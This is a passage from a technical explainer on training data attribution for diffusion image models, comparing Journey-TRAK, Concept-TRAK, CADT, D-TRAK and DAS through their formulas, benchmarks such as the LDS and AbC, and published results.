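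Restarting also shows when the model determines a particular feature. Georgiev and colleagues took a picture of a horse generated by a CIFAR-10 model, restarted the sampler from different steps, and used a classifier to measure how often the result was a horse. The likelihood rose steeply between about steps 650 and 500. In Stable Diffusion 2, they found similarly short intervals for features such as whether a woman's blouse would be white or dark.

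Theorists call these intervals critical windows. *Critical windows* (2024) examines whether they can be proved to exist for a broad family of data distributions. *Blink of an eye* (2025) works out simple cases. If the data form two round Gaussian clusters, the window in which a sample's cluster is determined has the same width in any number of dimensions, and it occurs earlier in sampling when the clusters are farther apart.

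The output function that Georgiev and colleagues wanted was the model's likelihood of generating the pictures in $p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x_t)$. That would take too much computation, so they made two substitutions. The first replaces the whole distribution with an estimate of its mean, which takes one run of the network. Rearranging the formula that mixes a picture with noise gives

$$\hat x_0^t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

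This estimates a mean because training minimises squared error, and the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possibilities. At $t = 500$ on the usual schedule, the formula subtracts 0.96 times the predicted noise and divides by 0.28, so any error in that prediction becomes about 3.4 times larger.

The second substitution replaces the likelihood of this estimated picture with the denoising loss at step $t$:

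$$f_t(\hat x_0^t,\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert\, \epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0^t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_i,\; t\right)\right\rVert^2$$

The program adds noise to $\hat x_0^t$ again, up to the level of step $t$, and measures how well the network predicts that noise. It uses $k = 20$ noise draws, and a low loss counts as a high likelihood.

Both substitutions can introduce errors. If half the restarted pictures would be horses and half deer, their mean is a blend that the sampler would never produce, and the loss is measured on that blend. The loss is also only a rough guide to what the model will generate. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, instead start from local differences in the score. The score is the direction of increasing probability, and the predicted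 noise encodes it.

### Why the training and query gradients differ

In the TRAK formula for a model whose output function is its training loss, the query and the training images all go through the same function. Journey-TRAK uses two functions. A training image changed the weights through the ordinary denoising loss, averaged over all timesteps, whereas the question about the query concerns only step $t$. For each of $M$ trained models, the algorithm does the following:

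1. Draw a random projection matrix $P$.
2. For each training image $z_i$, average the denoising loss over random timesteps and noise draws, differentiate it with respect to the weights, and project: $\phi_i = P^\top\nabla_\theta f_{\text{train}}(z_i,\theta)$. Stack these vectors as the rows of $\Phi$.
3. For each step $t$ of the query's trajectory, compute $\hat x_0^t$, differentiate $f_t$ and project: $g_t = P^\top\nabla_\theta f_t(\hat x_0^t,\theta)$.
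4. Compute the scores of all the training images for step $t$ as $\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}g_t$.

The final score is the average over the $M$ models. A positive score means the training image lowered the loss on the query at that denoising step, and so probably made the picture more likely. The same stored training gradients can be used for every step and every query, and computing each new $g_t$ takes one backward pass through the network instead of one through the whole sampling process.

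The calculation treats $x_t$ as fixed, so the score for step $t$ excludes any influence a training image had on how the sampler reached $x_t$.

Adding up an image's scores across all the steps could hide its influence, because the scores change a great deal from early steps to late ones. Georgiev and colleagues found that the scores for two steps about 500 apart were nearly uncorrelated. In one example, the model generated a red car on a grey background. A training picture of a red car on grass had the highest score in the early steps, when the shape of the car was forming. It had the lowest score later, possibly because of its different background. These high and low scores could cancel in a sum, leaving the picture with a total near zero.

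The horse shows a similar change. From about step 575, the training images with the highest scores were horses. After about step 500, those with the most negative scores were horses too. By then the sampler could no longer turn the picture into another animal, so the training images probably influenced only details such as the horse's colour, which an image of a different horse can push in the wrong direction.

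### The 2023 experiments

Georgiev and colleagues computed scores from 100 models trained on CIFAR-10 and 50 latent diffusion models trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. (The appendix gives 20 instead of 50.) They reduced each gradient to 4,096 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 16,384 for MS COCO.

To measure the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of each dataset, trained five models on each half, and repeated the comparison every 100 steps. Only the TRAK scores predicted the retrained models' losses along the whole trajectory on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity was competitive, especially near the start of sampling. That is plausible, since little more than a picture's rough layout and colours can be settled while it is still mostly noise.

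The removal test doesn't depend on the loss as a stand-in for likelihood. For 50 generated pictures from each dataset, it removes the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest TRAK scores at step 400 and retrains the model. It then restarts the sampler from $x_{400}$, using the retrained model only between steps 400 and 300 and the original model for the remaining steps. The effect is measured as the distance (FID) between 5,000 pictures generated this way and 5,000 that the original model made alone. Whichever number was removed, removing the images with the highest TRAK scores changed the pictures more than removing those most similar by CLIP or by pixels.

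They also tested whether the scores for one step apply to the finished picture. After removing the top-scoring training images for step 300 from CIFAR-10 and retraining, they regenerated 60 pictures from the original starting noise, using the new model for every step. The pictures changed substantially, so the scores for a single step can identify training images that matter to the whole process. For whole pictures, though, Zheng and colleagues later measured a higher LDS for D-TRAK than for Journey-TRAK.

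### A region of the picture

A short interval of steps may settle several features at once, such as a bird and the branch that it sits on. To separate them, Georgiev and colleagues drew a mask $b$ over the picture, with ones inside the chosen region and zeros outside, and applied it to the error before squaring:

$$f_t^{\,b} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert\, b\odot\left(\epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta(\cdot\,,t)\right)\right\rVert^2$$

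The symbol $\odot$ means position-by-position multiplication, and the dot stands for the same noisy picture as before. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. For pictures from a model trained on MS COCO, the top training images at step 400 matched the object under each hand-drawn mask. This evidence consists of examples, with no retraining test of the masked scores.

A mask limits the error to one region, but the noise predicted there still depends on the rest of the noisy picture, so the gradient for the bird also reflects the branch. Each score is for a whole training image and doesn't show which part of it mattered.

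*Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second problem with a separate network. The network receives a generated picture, a region in it, the prompt and a candidate training image, and draws a box around the part of the training image that contributed. Nguyen and colleagues trained it using a tool that learns several objects from one image and can then generate them in new scenes, so the source of each object was known. The network doesn't compute gradients through the image generator. Its accuracy on ordinary training data depends on how well it generalises from these artificial examples.

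A mask can also follow motion instead of an object's outline. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) weighted each location in a video clip by how much it moves, so that a static background hardly affects the gradient. They replaced the inverse curvature matrix with the identity, which leaves a comparison of gradient directions. Fine-tuning on the 10 per cent of clips with the best scores matched or beat fine-tuning on all of them for motion quality. People preferred the resulting videos to those of the original model 74.1 per cent of the time. The scores are therefore useful for choosing clips, although a clip can be good training material without having shaped an existing video.

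### A style or an object

Masks can't separate things that occupy the same pixels. In a pencil drawing of Pikachu, every line belongs to both the character and the style. The character's owner would want to find training images of Pikachu, but TRAK tends to return pencil drawings of other things. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) changes both loss functions to address this problem.

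The method compares two predictions for the same noisy image, one with the full prompt $c$ ("pencil drawing of Pikachu") and one with a prompt $c_-$ that omits the concept ("pencil drawing"):

$$d = \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c_-)$$

Much of what the two prompts have in common cancels, and $d$ is roughly what the word "Pikachu" adds at this step. To ask about the style, one would remove "pencil drawing" instead. The utility loss, which plays the role of the output function, is

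$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\lVert\, \text{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c) + \lambda_c\, d\,\right] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the bracket is treated as a constant when differentiating. The gradient for one noisy image is then $-2\lambda_c J^\top d$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the weights. A small step against this gradient moves the prediction further along $d$, which makes the picture more like Pikachu, so the gradient shows which weights matter for the concept.

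The training loss for image $x_0^i$ has the same structure:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\lVert\, \text{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c) + \lambda_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\lVert \hat x_0 - x_0^i\rVert^2\right] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the one-step estimate of the clean picture. The added term points away from the training image, but the sampler subtracts predicted noise, so adding it moves the result towards the training image. The attribution score combines the two gradients in the usual way:

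$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}^\top\, H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$$

A training image's attribution score for a concept is high when the weight changes that would strengthen the concept would also bring the output closer to that image.

Two further changes make the gradients more stable. The method obtains noisy versions of a training image by running a deterministic sampler backwards from it, instead of adding random noise. It also scales the gradient from each timestep to length 1, so that steps with large gradients don't dominate. Because of this scaling, the constants $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_t$ no longer matter.

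The influence function allows any output function, so changing the utility loss only changes what is being attributed. Changing the training loss is a bigger departure, because the derivation of the influence function uses the gradient of the loss that trained the network, and the network was not trained on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$. This makes the score harder to interpret as an estimate of what would happen if the training image were missing. Park, Lai and colleagues justify using $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ with better results and with the hypothesis that meaningful changes to a picture run along the surface formed by realistic noisy images.

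### Tests with missing combinations

Park, Lai and colleagues first tested the method on a model trained on 10,000 artificial pictures of red or blue triangles and circles, with every red triangle left out. The model could still generate red triangles by combining what it had learned. For each generated picture, they scored the training images separately for shape and colour, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring images matched it on that attribute. They repeated the test on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 face photographs, after removing all those of smiling men with glasses.

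The table shows the results for the combinations missing from training. DAS is another gradient-based method for whole images.

| Method | Red triangle: shape | Red triangle: colour | Red triangle: average | Smiling man with glasses: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TRAK | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
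| Highest possible with a single ranking | | | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last row follows from the design of the test. A whole-image method gives one ranking per picture, so the same ten images are used for both questions. No training image is both red and a triangle, so each can be correct for at most one question, and the average can't exceed 0.50. With faces, each training image can match at most two of the three attributes. DAS reached the maximum in both tests. The results show that one ranking isn't enough for several questions, but they provide little evidence about how well DAS estimates influence on the whole picture. Park, Lai and colleagues say that their comparisons aren't criticisms of methods built for another task.

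When the training set did include the combination, DAS and Concept-TRAK both scored 1.00 on the shapes, and DAS scored 0.96 on the faces against 0.92 for Concept-TRAK. Whole-image methods also do well on questions about a concept in general. With query gradients averaged over 256 generated pictures that shared an attribute, DAS, D-TRAK and Concept-TRAK all scored 1.00 on the faces.

These tests check whether a training image contains the concept, not whether it influenced how the model generates that concept. For pictures of jaguars from Stable Diffusion, Concept-TRAK found jaguars only 19 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for cats, and sometimes returned tigers. Park, Lai and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a rare animal partly from similar ones. If so, the test wrongly counts some of the tigers as errors.

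They decided against the LDS because many attributes are common. A random half of the face data still contains thousands of people with a given attribute, so a model retrained on that half draws the attribute about as well as before. Compute was also an obstacle, since they estimated that training one minimally useful text-to-image model on MS COCO would take about 8 GPU-days, and the LDS needs dozens of models.

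### How the AbC benchmark creates known answers

Nobody knows which training images influenced a given picture from a large text-to-image model. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) therefore made pictures with a known influence. Their benchmark, Attribution by Customization (AbC), fine-tunes a trained model on an exemplar, either a photograph of one object or a small set of images in one style. The fine-tuning links the exemplar to a new word, V\*, so prompts such as "a watercolor painting of V\* cat" produce new pictures that the exemplar must have influenced.

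Wang, Efros and colleagues made more than 18,000 models and 4 million pictures, with each fine-tuning run taking about six minutes. An attribution method has to find the exemplars among a million random images from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The usual measure, Recall@10, is the share of exemplars that appear in the method's top ten results. Standard image-similarity networks scored 0.19 to 0.55 for objects and 0.17 to 0.23 for styles, compared with about 0.00001 by chance.

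The answer key is incomplete, because images from the original training also influenced each picture, but the test counts them as wrong. The test also covers an unusually easy case, in which one image or a few have a strong, recent effect. When Wang, Efros and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 unrelated images instead, a method's AbC score predicted its performance less well. In 2024, *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* nevertheless called AbC the only practical test for large text-to-image models.

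Park, Lai and colleagues changed the benchmark by freezing the weights of Stable Diffusion and training only the vector that represents the new word. They then added the parts of their method one by one, testing on 48 of the resulting pictures with 100,000 LAION images as the alternatives.

| Version | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| TRAK with the ordinary denoising loss | 0.04 |
| + concept utility loss | 0.261 |
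| + new training loss | 0.335 |
| + deterministic noisy images | 0.564 |
| + gradients scaled to length 1 | 0.955 |

The two new losses account for about a third of the improvement, and the largest gain came from scaling the gradients, which does not involve concepts. These shares could differ if the changes were made in a different order. Averaging over 256 pictures again removed most of the difference between the methods, with scores of 0.91 for Concept-TRAK, 0.895 for DAS and 0.89 for D-TRAK.

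In the original benchmark, the exemplars changed the model's weights. This version froze the weights, so the exemplars changed only the new word's vector and had no effect on the weights whose gradients the score uses. A high recall therefore shows that Concept-TRAK can recognise the images that define a concept, but doesn't show that it can trace how training images shaped the weights.

### How a response develops over steps and layers

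Two training images can have the same influence score even if one matters while the outline forms and the other when the details appear. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (October 2026) tries to preserve this difference by comparing what happens inside the network.

Its method, CADT, runs the network twice on the same noisy image $x_t$, once with the target condition $y_c$ and once with a reference condition $y_{\text{ref}}$ that differs in a single factor, such as "red" against "blue". At each chosen layer $\ell$ it records the activations $H_\ell$, the intermediate numbers that the layer computes, and subtracts:

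$$\mathcal{R}^\ell(x,t) = H_\ell(x_t,t,y_c) - H_\ell(x_t,t,y_{\text{ref}})$$

This difference is the counterfactual response. CADT measures its strength at each step and the direction in which it changes between steps, and gives less weight to changes that vary with the noise draw. Together these measurements form a response trajectory, one for each training image and one for the query. The attribution score compares them in blocks $b$, each covering one part of the network at one stage:

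$$K(q,x_i) = \sum_b w_b\; h_b(q)^\top\left(Z_b^\top Z_b+\lambda I\right)^{-1}h_b(x_i)$$

The vector $h_b$ holds the standardised measurements for one image, the rows of $Z_b$ are the vectors for all the training images, and $w_b$ is a fixed weight. Each term has the form of a ridge-regularised TRAK score, but with activations in place of gradients. The formula therefore compares how the trained model responds to two images and doesn't measure how a training image changed the weights. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* proves an exact result about removing one image's measurements from $Z_b$, but cautions that this isn't equivalent to retraining without the image.

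On another set of coloured shapes without red triangles, 92 per cent of CADT's top ten images had the right shape and 94 per cent had the right colour. D-TRAK's top images almost always had the right colour, but only 1 per cent had the right shape. This was the reverse of its result in the Concept-TRAK experiment, so the feature that dominates a whole-image ranking evidently depends on details of the model and the set-up.

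On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the researchers trained a model on 59 of the classes with only the labels "animal" and "plant". They then checked whether the five training images each method ranked highest belonged to the same class as the generated picture. CADT scored 21.7 per cent, D-TRAK 18.5 and Journey-TRAK 2.0, compared with about 1.7 for chance. All the methods had to use the same single checkpoint, so Journey-TRAK could not average over many models as it did in 2023.

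A third test measured how well each method traced generated "plants" to animals that had been relabelled as plants before training. These animals made up 37.5 per cent of CADT's top ten sources and 33.5 per cent of D-TRAK's. Leaving out the inverse matrix, which was so important in TRAK, and comparing CADT's measurements by cosine similarity raised the figure to 50.7 per cent, with only a small loss on genuine plants.

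The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA on paintings from five ArtBench styles, then generated cats and dogs in each style. CADT's top ten training images had the right style 89 per cent of the time, while no other method exceeded 22 per cent. They had the right animal only 15 per cent of the time, probably because the model had learned to draw cats and dogs from Stable Diffusion's original training data, which wasn't among the candidates. The comparisons on CIFAR-100 and ArtBench don't include Concept-TRAK, the closest competitor.

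To show what a single score leaves out, the researchers found 12 pairs of butterfly photographs with nearly equal Concept-TRAK scores for the same generated butterfly. In the pair they examined in detail, the contributions came from different timesteps. Across all the pairs, the median distance between the model's internal responses to the two photographs was 0.656, compared with 0.451 for the same image under different noise. The responses differ by more than chance, but two different photographs should produce different activations anyway. The test also doesn't show that the difference affected the generated butterfly.

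Retraining gives some evidence that CADT's scores are linked to influence. In a test with two painting styles, deleting all the images of one style raised the denoising error on that style more than deleting the same number at random, but this doesn't test CADT's ranking. In a second experiment, the researchers deleted the images that CADT scored highest, and the retrained models shifted more, and more consistently, than after random deletion. They didn't run the same deletion with the top images of TRAK or Concept-TRAK, so it remains unknown whether following the whole trajectory predicts the effect of a deletion better than a single score does.

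## Why gradients of a different function can give better scores

If the output function is the denoising loss on the generated picture, influence theory requires denoising-loss gradients for both the query and the training image. But Zheng and colleagues found by luck that gradients of a different function, the squared length of the predicted noise, better predict changes in the denoising loss. They call the method D-TRAK (diffusion-TRAK) and describe the choice of function as theoretically unjustified.

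D-TRAK uses TRAK's formula for a single model, with a ridge term:

$$\tau_j = \phi(\hat x)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\phi(x_j)$$

In TRAK, the features $\phi(x)$ are the projected gradient of the denoising loss $\ell$. In D-TRAK, they are the projected gradient of

$$\ell_{\text{sq}}(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

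This function measures how large the network's prediction is, regardless of whether the prediction is right. To get a high LDS, the scores still have to predict the denoising loss of retrained models.

### Two gradients that differ in one factor

Let $J$ again be the network's Jacobian, the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the weights, with one row for each pixel value. By the chain rule,

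$$\nabla\ell = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[J^\top(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{sq}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[J^\top\epsilon_\theta\right].$$

Both gradients are weighted sums of the rows of $J$. The loss weights each row by the prediction error at that pixel, and the squared norm weights it by the prediction itself. Suppose the true noise at two pixels is $(1.0, -0.5)$ and the network predicts $(0.9, -0.6)$. The weights are then $(-0.1, -0.1)$ for the loss and $(0.9, -0.6)$ for the squared norm. For a well-trained network the errors are small, so the loss gradient is what remains after two nearly equal vectors cancel. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the squared norm retains more of the information in $J$.

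One experiment blended the two functions so that the factor multiplying $J^\top$ became $\eta\,\epsilon_\theta - (1-\eta)\,\epsilon$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 1$ this is D-TRAK. At $\eta = 0.5$ it is half the prediction error, which gives TRAK, since a constant factor doesn't change the ranking. TRAK, the choice that theory recommends, had the lowest LDS of all the blends, and the LDS rose steadily as $\eta$ moved from 0.5 towards 0 or 1.

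The rise towards $\eta = 0$ is the more surprising half of this result, because the factor there is just $-\epsilon$, the random noise that the program added to the picture. Writing $r = \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$ for the error makes the pattern clearer:

$$\eta\,\epsilon_\theta - (1-\eta)\,\epsilon = (2\eta - 1)\,\epsilon + \eta\, r$$

The noise term disappears only at $\eta = 0.5$, and the scores improve as more of it returns. So weighting the rows of $J$ by something other than the error seems to be enough to get better scores, and the prediction's size doesn't seem to be what matters.

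Other substitute functions support this. The table gives the LDS on generated images for CIFAR-2, the set of 5,000 photographs of cars and horses, with gradients projected to 4,096 numbers.

| Function differentiated | 10 timesteps | 100 timesteps | 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss (TRAK) | 5.14 | 12.05 | 15.46 |
| Denoising loss with the weights from the probability bound | 3.49 | 3.83 | 5.80 |
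| Squared norm of the predicted noise (D-TRAK) | 16.20 | 22.62 | 23.94 |
| Sum of absolute values | 15.10 | 21.99 | 23.78 |
| Average over all pixels | 16.76 | 20.82 | 21.48 |
| Largest absolute value | 3.99 | 8.11 | 15.94 |

The average over all pixels gives every row of $J$ the same weight. It contains almost no information about a picture, yet its gradients work nearly as well as those of the squared norm. The largest absolute value works poorly with few timesteps, perhaps because its gradient uses only one row of $J$ at a time.

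### How large the advantage is

For their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues used the retraining-free setting. They took all gradients from the final checkpoint of the one model under study, with one noise draw per timestep, and projected each one to $k = 32{,}768$ numbers. For the test with the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, they used ArtBench-2, which contains 5,000 paintings in two styles.

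| LDS on generated images | TRAK, 10 timesteps | TRAK, 100 timesteps | D-TRAK, 10 timesteps | D-TRAK, 100 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5.78 | 15.87 | 18.82 | 25.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.20 | 10.33 | 11.05 | 16.11 |
| ArtBench-2 | 7.78 | 20.02 | 24.16 | 26.53 |

D-TRAK with 10 timesteps scores higher than TRAK with 100 on all three datasets, using a tenth of the gradients. It also beats the datamodel regression, which scored only 12.81 on CIFAR-2 after 512 training runs.

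The spread of timesteps affects TRAK much more than D-TRAK. With 100 gradients per image on CIFAR-2, TRAK scored 16.13 when the gradients came from 100 evenly spaced timesteps and 9.13 when they came from 10 timesteps with 10 noise draws each. Taking them from the 100 least noisy timesteps gave 8.97. D-TRAK scored 26.02, 22.07 and 25.16 in these three cases.

D-TRAK works best with the final weights, while TRAK, like TracIn, works better with an earlier checkpoint, probably because loss gradients shrink as the model's errors do. On ArtBench-2, TRAK came close to D-TRAK when it used its best checkpoint and all 1,000 timesteps. But finding that checkpoint requires computing the scores many times and testing each set of scores against retrained models.

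Averaging over several trained models also narrows the gap. With eight models and 100 timesteps, TRAK scored 26.50 on ArtBench-2 and D-TRAK scored 27.20, a difference within the margin of error. On CIFAR-2 the gap remained large, with TRAK at 20.67 and D-TRAK at 27.75. Loss gradients therefore carry much of the same information, at least for the fine-tuned model, but extracting it takes far more computation.

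This suggests that noise is one cause. Park and colleagues argue in *Concept-TRAK* that the denoising loss depends on the random draw twice, through the noisy image and through the noise that the network has to predict, so its gradient needs a lot of averaging. The squared norm depends on the draw only through the noisy image. Consistent with this, going from 10 to 1,000 timesteps triples TRAK's LDS in the first table, while D-TRAK's rises by about half. However, the blend at $\eta = 0$ does better than TRAK even though its gradient also contains the random draw twice, which this explanation does not easily account for.

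The ridge term is a weak point in all these comparisons. Zheng and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 5 million on the benchmark itself and reported each method's best result. This treats TRAK and D-TRAK equally, but most users have no such benchmark for choosing $\lambda$.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a removal test on 60 generated pictures, deleting the 1,000 highest-scoring training images for each, a fifth of the set. On CIFAR-2, the median distance between the pictures generated before and after removal was 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK. On ArtBench-2, where they compared latents instead of pixels, the medians were 187.61 for D-TRAK and 168.37 for TRAK. One picture of a car became a mixture of a car and a horse after D-TRAK's removals, but remained a car after TRAK's. D-TRAK also did better at the task Journey-TRAK was designed for, which is attributing the partly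 denoised pictures at individual steps. Removing D-TRAK's top images changed the pictures at steps 400 and 300 more than removing those chosen by an eight-model version of Journey-TRAK, although D-TRAK gives the same ranking for every step.

### Comparing the two models directly

In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue that the loss is the wrong thing to attribute. Their method, DAS, appeared in the tests of Concept-TRAK.

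One objection to using a loss difference to measure influence is that it can miss changes in the model's predictions. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the true noise, and two models can be equally far from it in different directions. Suppose the true noise at two pixels is $(0,0)$, the original model predicts $(1,0)$, and the model retrained without one training image predicts $(0,1)$. Both have a loss of 1, so the loss difference is zero and the removed image appears to have had no influence. But the predictions differ, and the sampler would produce different pictures from them. In terms of probability, a loss difference compares each model's distribution with the data distribution, and only indirectly compares the models with each other.

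To check this, Lin and colleagues generated 60 pictures with a CIFAR-2 model, removed 1,000 random training images for each, retrained the model, and regenerated the picture from the same noise. The distance between the two pictures had a correlation of 0.257 with the difference in loss and 0.485 with the difference in predicted noise. In two of the pairs, the losses differed by only 0.0007, the smallest gap of all, yet the pictures were among the five that changed most. The difference in predicted noise is the better measure of how much a picture changed, but a correlation of 0.485 still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

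DAS therefore tries to estimate the squared distance between the two models' predictions on noisy versions of the generated picture:

$$\tau_j \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t) - \epsilon_{\theta_{-j}}(\hat x_t,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The derivation resembles TRAK's. Linearising the network turns the difference between the predictions into $J(\theta - \theta_{-j})$, and one step of Newton's method estimates the change in the weights. For a squared error and one output per image, the curvature matrix is $G^\top G$, where the rows of $G$ are the training images' gradients $g_j$. With $r_j$ for the prediction error on image $j$, the score at each timestep is

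$$\tau_j = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\left(\frac{g(\hat x)^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g_j\, r_j}{1 - g_j^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g_j}\right)^{2}\,\right].$$

Inside the brackets is the leave-one-out formula from TRAK's derivation, with the leverage correction still in the denominator.

The formula also helps to explain why TRAK gives worse scores when it differentiates the denoising loss. For classifiers, TRAK keeps the error $1-p$ out of the gradients and puts it in the matrix $Q$, which is possible because that error is a single number. In the TRAK paper's experiments, differentiating a classifier's loss instead gave worse scores, even for predicting the loss. A diffusion model's error on a CIFAR image has 3,072 entries, each multiplying a different row of $J$. Using the loss as the output function therefore mixes the errors into the features, whereas DAS keeps the two separate.

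In practice, the program still has to differentiate a single number, and later papers differ on which one DAS uses. Park and colleagues describe it as the sum of the absolute values of the predicted noise. Liu and colleagues describe it as the sum of the outputs in one passage and as the denoising loss in another. If Park and colleagues are right, DAS differentiates a function that Zheng and colleagues had already tried, so its better results must come from the other parts of the formula.

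Those results are clearly better. Lin and colleagues measured the following LDS values on generated images. Here, CelebA is a set of 5,000 face photographs, and ArtBench-5 is a set of 12,500 paintings in five styles.

| Dataset | D-TRAK, 100 timesteps | DAS, 10 timesteps | DAS, 100 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 25.67 | 20.88 | 30.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.11 | 15.24 | 23.69 |
| CelebA | 21.47 | 28.73 | 30.68 |
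| ArtBench-2 | 26.53 | 30.81 | 32.31 |
| ArtBench-5 | 23.85 | 31.74 | 32.77 |

Lin and colleagues say they trained one model per subset for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe three for every dataset, yet both papers report the same figures for the older methods. If the benchmarks do differ, the extra noise from using only one model per subset should lower DAS's scores, so the difference is unlikely to explain its lead. DAS also did better in the removal test, with median distances of 10.58 on CIFAR-2 and 203.76 on ArtBench-2.

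Lin and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the computation, all on CIFAR-2:

- **Averaging the gradients over timesteps** means that the program evaluates the formula once instead of once per timestep. Scaling the gradients before averaging raised the LDS from 20.01 to 21.24 with 10 timesteps and made almost no difference with 100.
- **Using only part of the network**, the half that turns its internal representation back into an image, lowered the LDS from 29.60 to 27.54.
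- **Scoring only a shortlist**, the 1,000 training images most similar to the query according to CLIP, lowered it from 29.60 to 23.31. That loses most of the advantage over D-TRAK, which is a further sign that influential images often don't resemble the output.

### What squaring does to the sign and the sum

DAS scores are squared distances, so they can't be negative. If removing one painting would make a generated picture less likely and removing another would make it more likely, the two paintings still get the same score when both removals shift the predicted noise by the same amount. That is acceptable for finding images that influenced the picture in either direction, but a payment scheme based on these scores would also reward artists whose work made the picture less likely.

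It is strange, then, that DAS does so well on the LDS, which tests predictions of the loss, a quantity that can go up or down. Some algebra helps. Write $\theta'$ for the weights after retraining. For any noise draw,

$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon_{\theta}-\epsilon\rVert^2 = \lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 + 2\,(\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_\theta)^\top(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon).$$

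The left side is the change in the loss. The first term on the right is the squared distance that DAS estimates, and the second, the cross term, can have either sign. In the two-pixel example, the terms are $2$ and $-2$, so the loss didn't change.

For a tiny change in the weights, the cross term is much larger than the squared distance, and an ordinary influence function estimates only the cross term. But computing the LDS involves removing half the training set, which is not a tiny change, so the squared distance may be a large part of the change in the loss, especially where the original model's errors are small. Consistent with this, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing groups of images mostly raised the loss on a generated picture, although their influence functions predicted that it would sometimes raise and sometimes lower it. A score that is always positive may therefore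 do only slightly worse on the LDS.

Lin and colleagues justify using the LDS differently. They argue that the cross term is zero because the error of the best possible estimator is uncorrelated with anything one can compute from its input. The loss difference and the squared distance would then be equal up to sign, and their objection to loss differences would no longer apply. However, their own experiment, with correlations of 0.257 and 0.485, shows that the two quantities differ. The principle holds on average over the images that an ideal model was trained on, whereas the test concerns an imperfect model and one generated image. Lin and colleagues also apply the principle to the retrained model, which would imply that removing data always lowers the loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw the opposite.

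Adding up squared scores causes another problem. If $v_j$ is the change in the predicted noise from removing image $j$, and the changes simply add up, then removing a group gives

$$\Big\lVert\sum_j v_j\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_j\lVert v_j\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{j<k}v_j^\top v_k.$$

Summing the DAS scores gives only the first part. If two images each move one output by 1, removing both gives a squared distance of 4 when they move it in the same direction and 0 when they move it in opposite directions, but the summed score is 2 either way. Half of CIFAR-2 is 2,500 images, or about 3.1 million pairs, so the sum is reliable only if most of the pairs cancel out. Lin and colleagues list the assumption that influences add up among the method's limitations.

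This matters when scoring an artist or a style. *GUDA* added the TRAK and D-TRAK scores of single images to get group scores, and also tried the mean, the maximum and the mean of the highest few. Summing signed scores follows from the linear approximation, but for DAS the same approximation would require adding the changes $v_j$ before squaring.

Squaring may also raise the LDS for a reason unrelated to the theory. It turns scores of 0.1 and 0.4 into 0.01 and 0.16, so the many small scores, which are mostly noise, count for less in the sum. TRAK's thresholding step has a similar effect, but D-TRAK's formula leaves it out.

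Lin and colleagues' explanation of D-TRAK itself is less convincing. They suggest that taking gradients of the squared norm works because it removes the true noise from the comparison, so that D-TRAK estimates how much the norm of the prediction changes. But Zheng and colleagues had already found that D-TRAK fails to predict changes in the squared norm. When they made it the quantity to predict instead of the denoising loss, D-TRAK's LDS on generated images fell from 22.62 to 0.15, which is no better than chance.

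### A change in the curvature matrix

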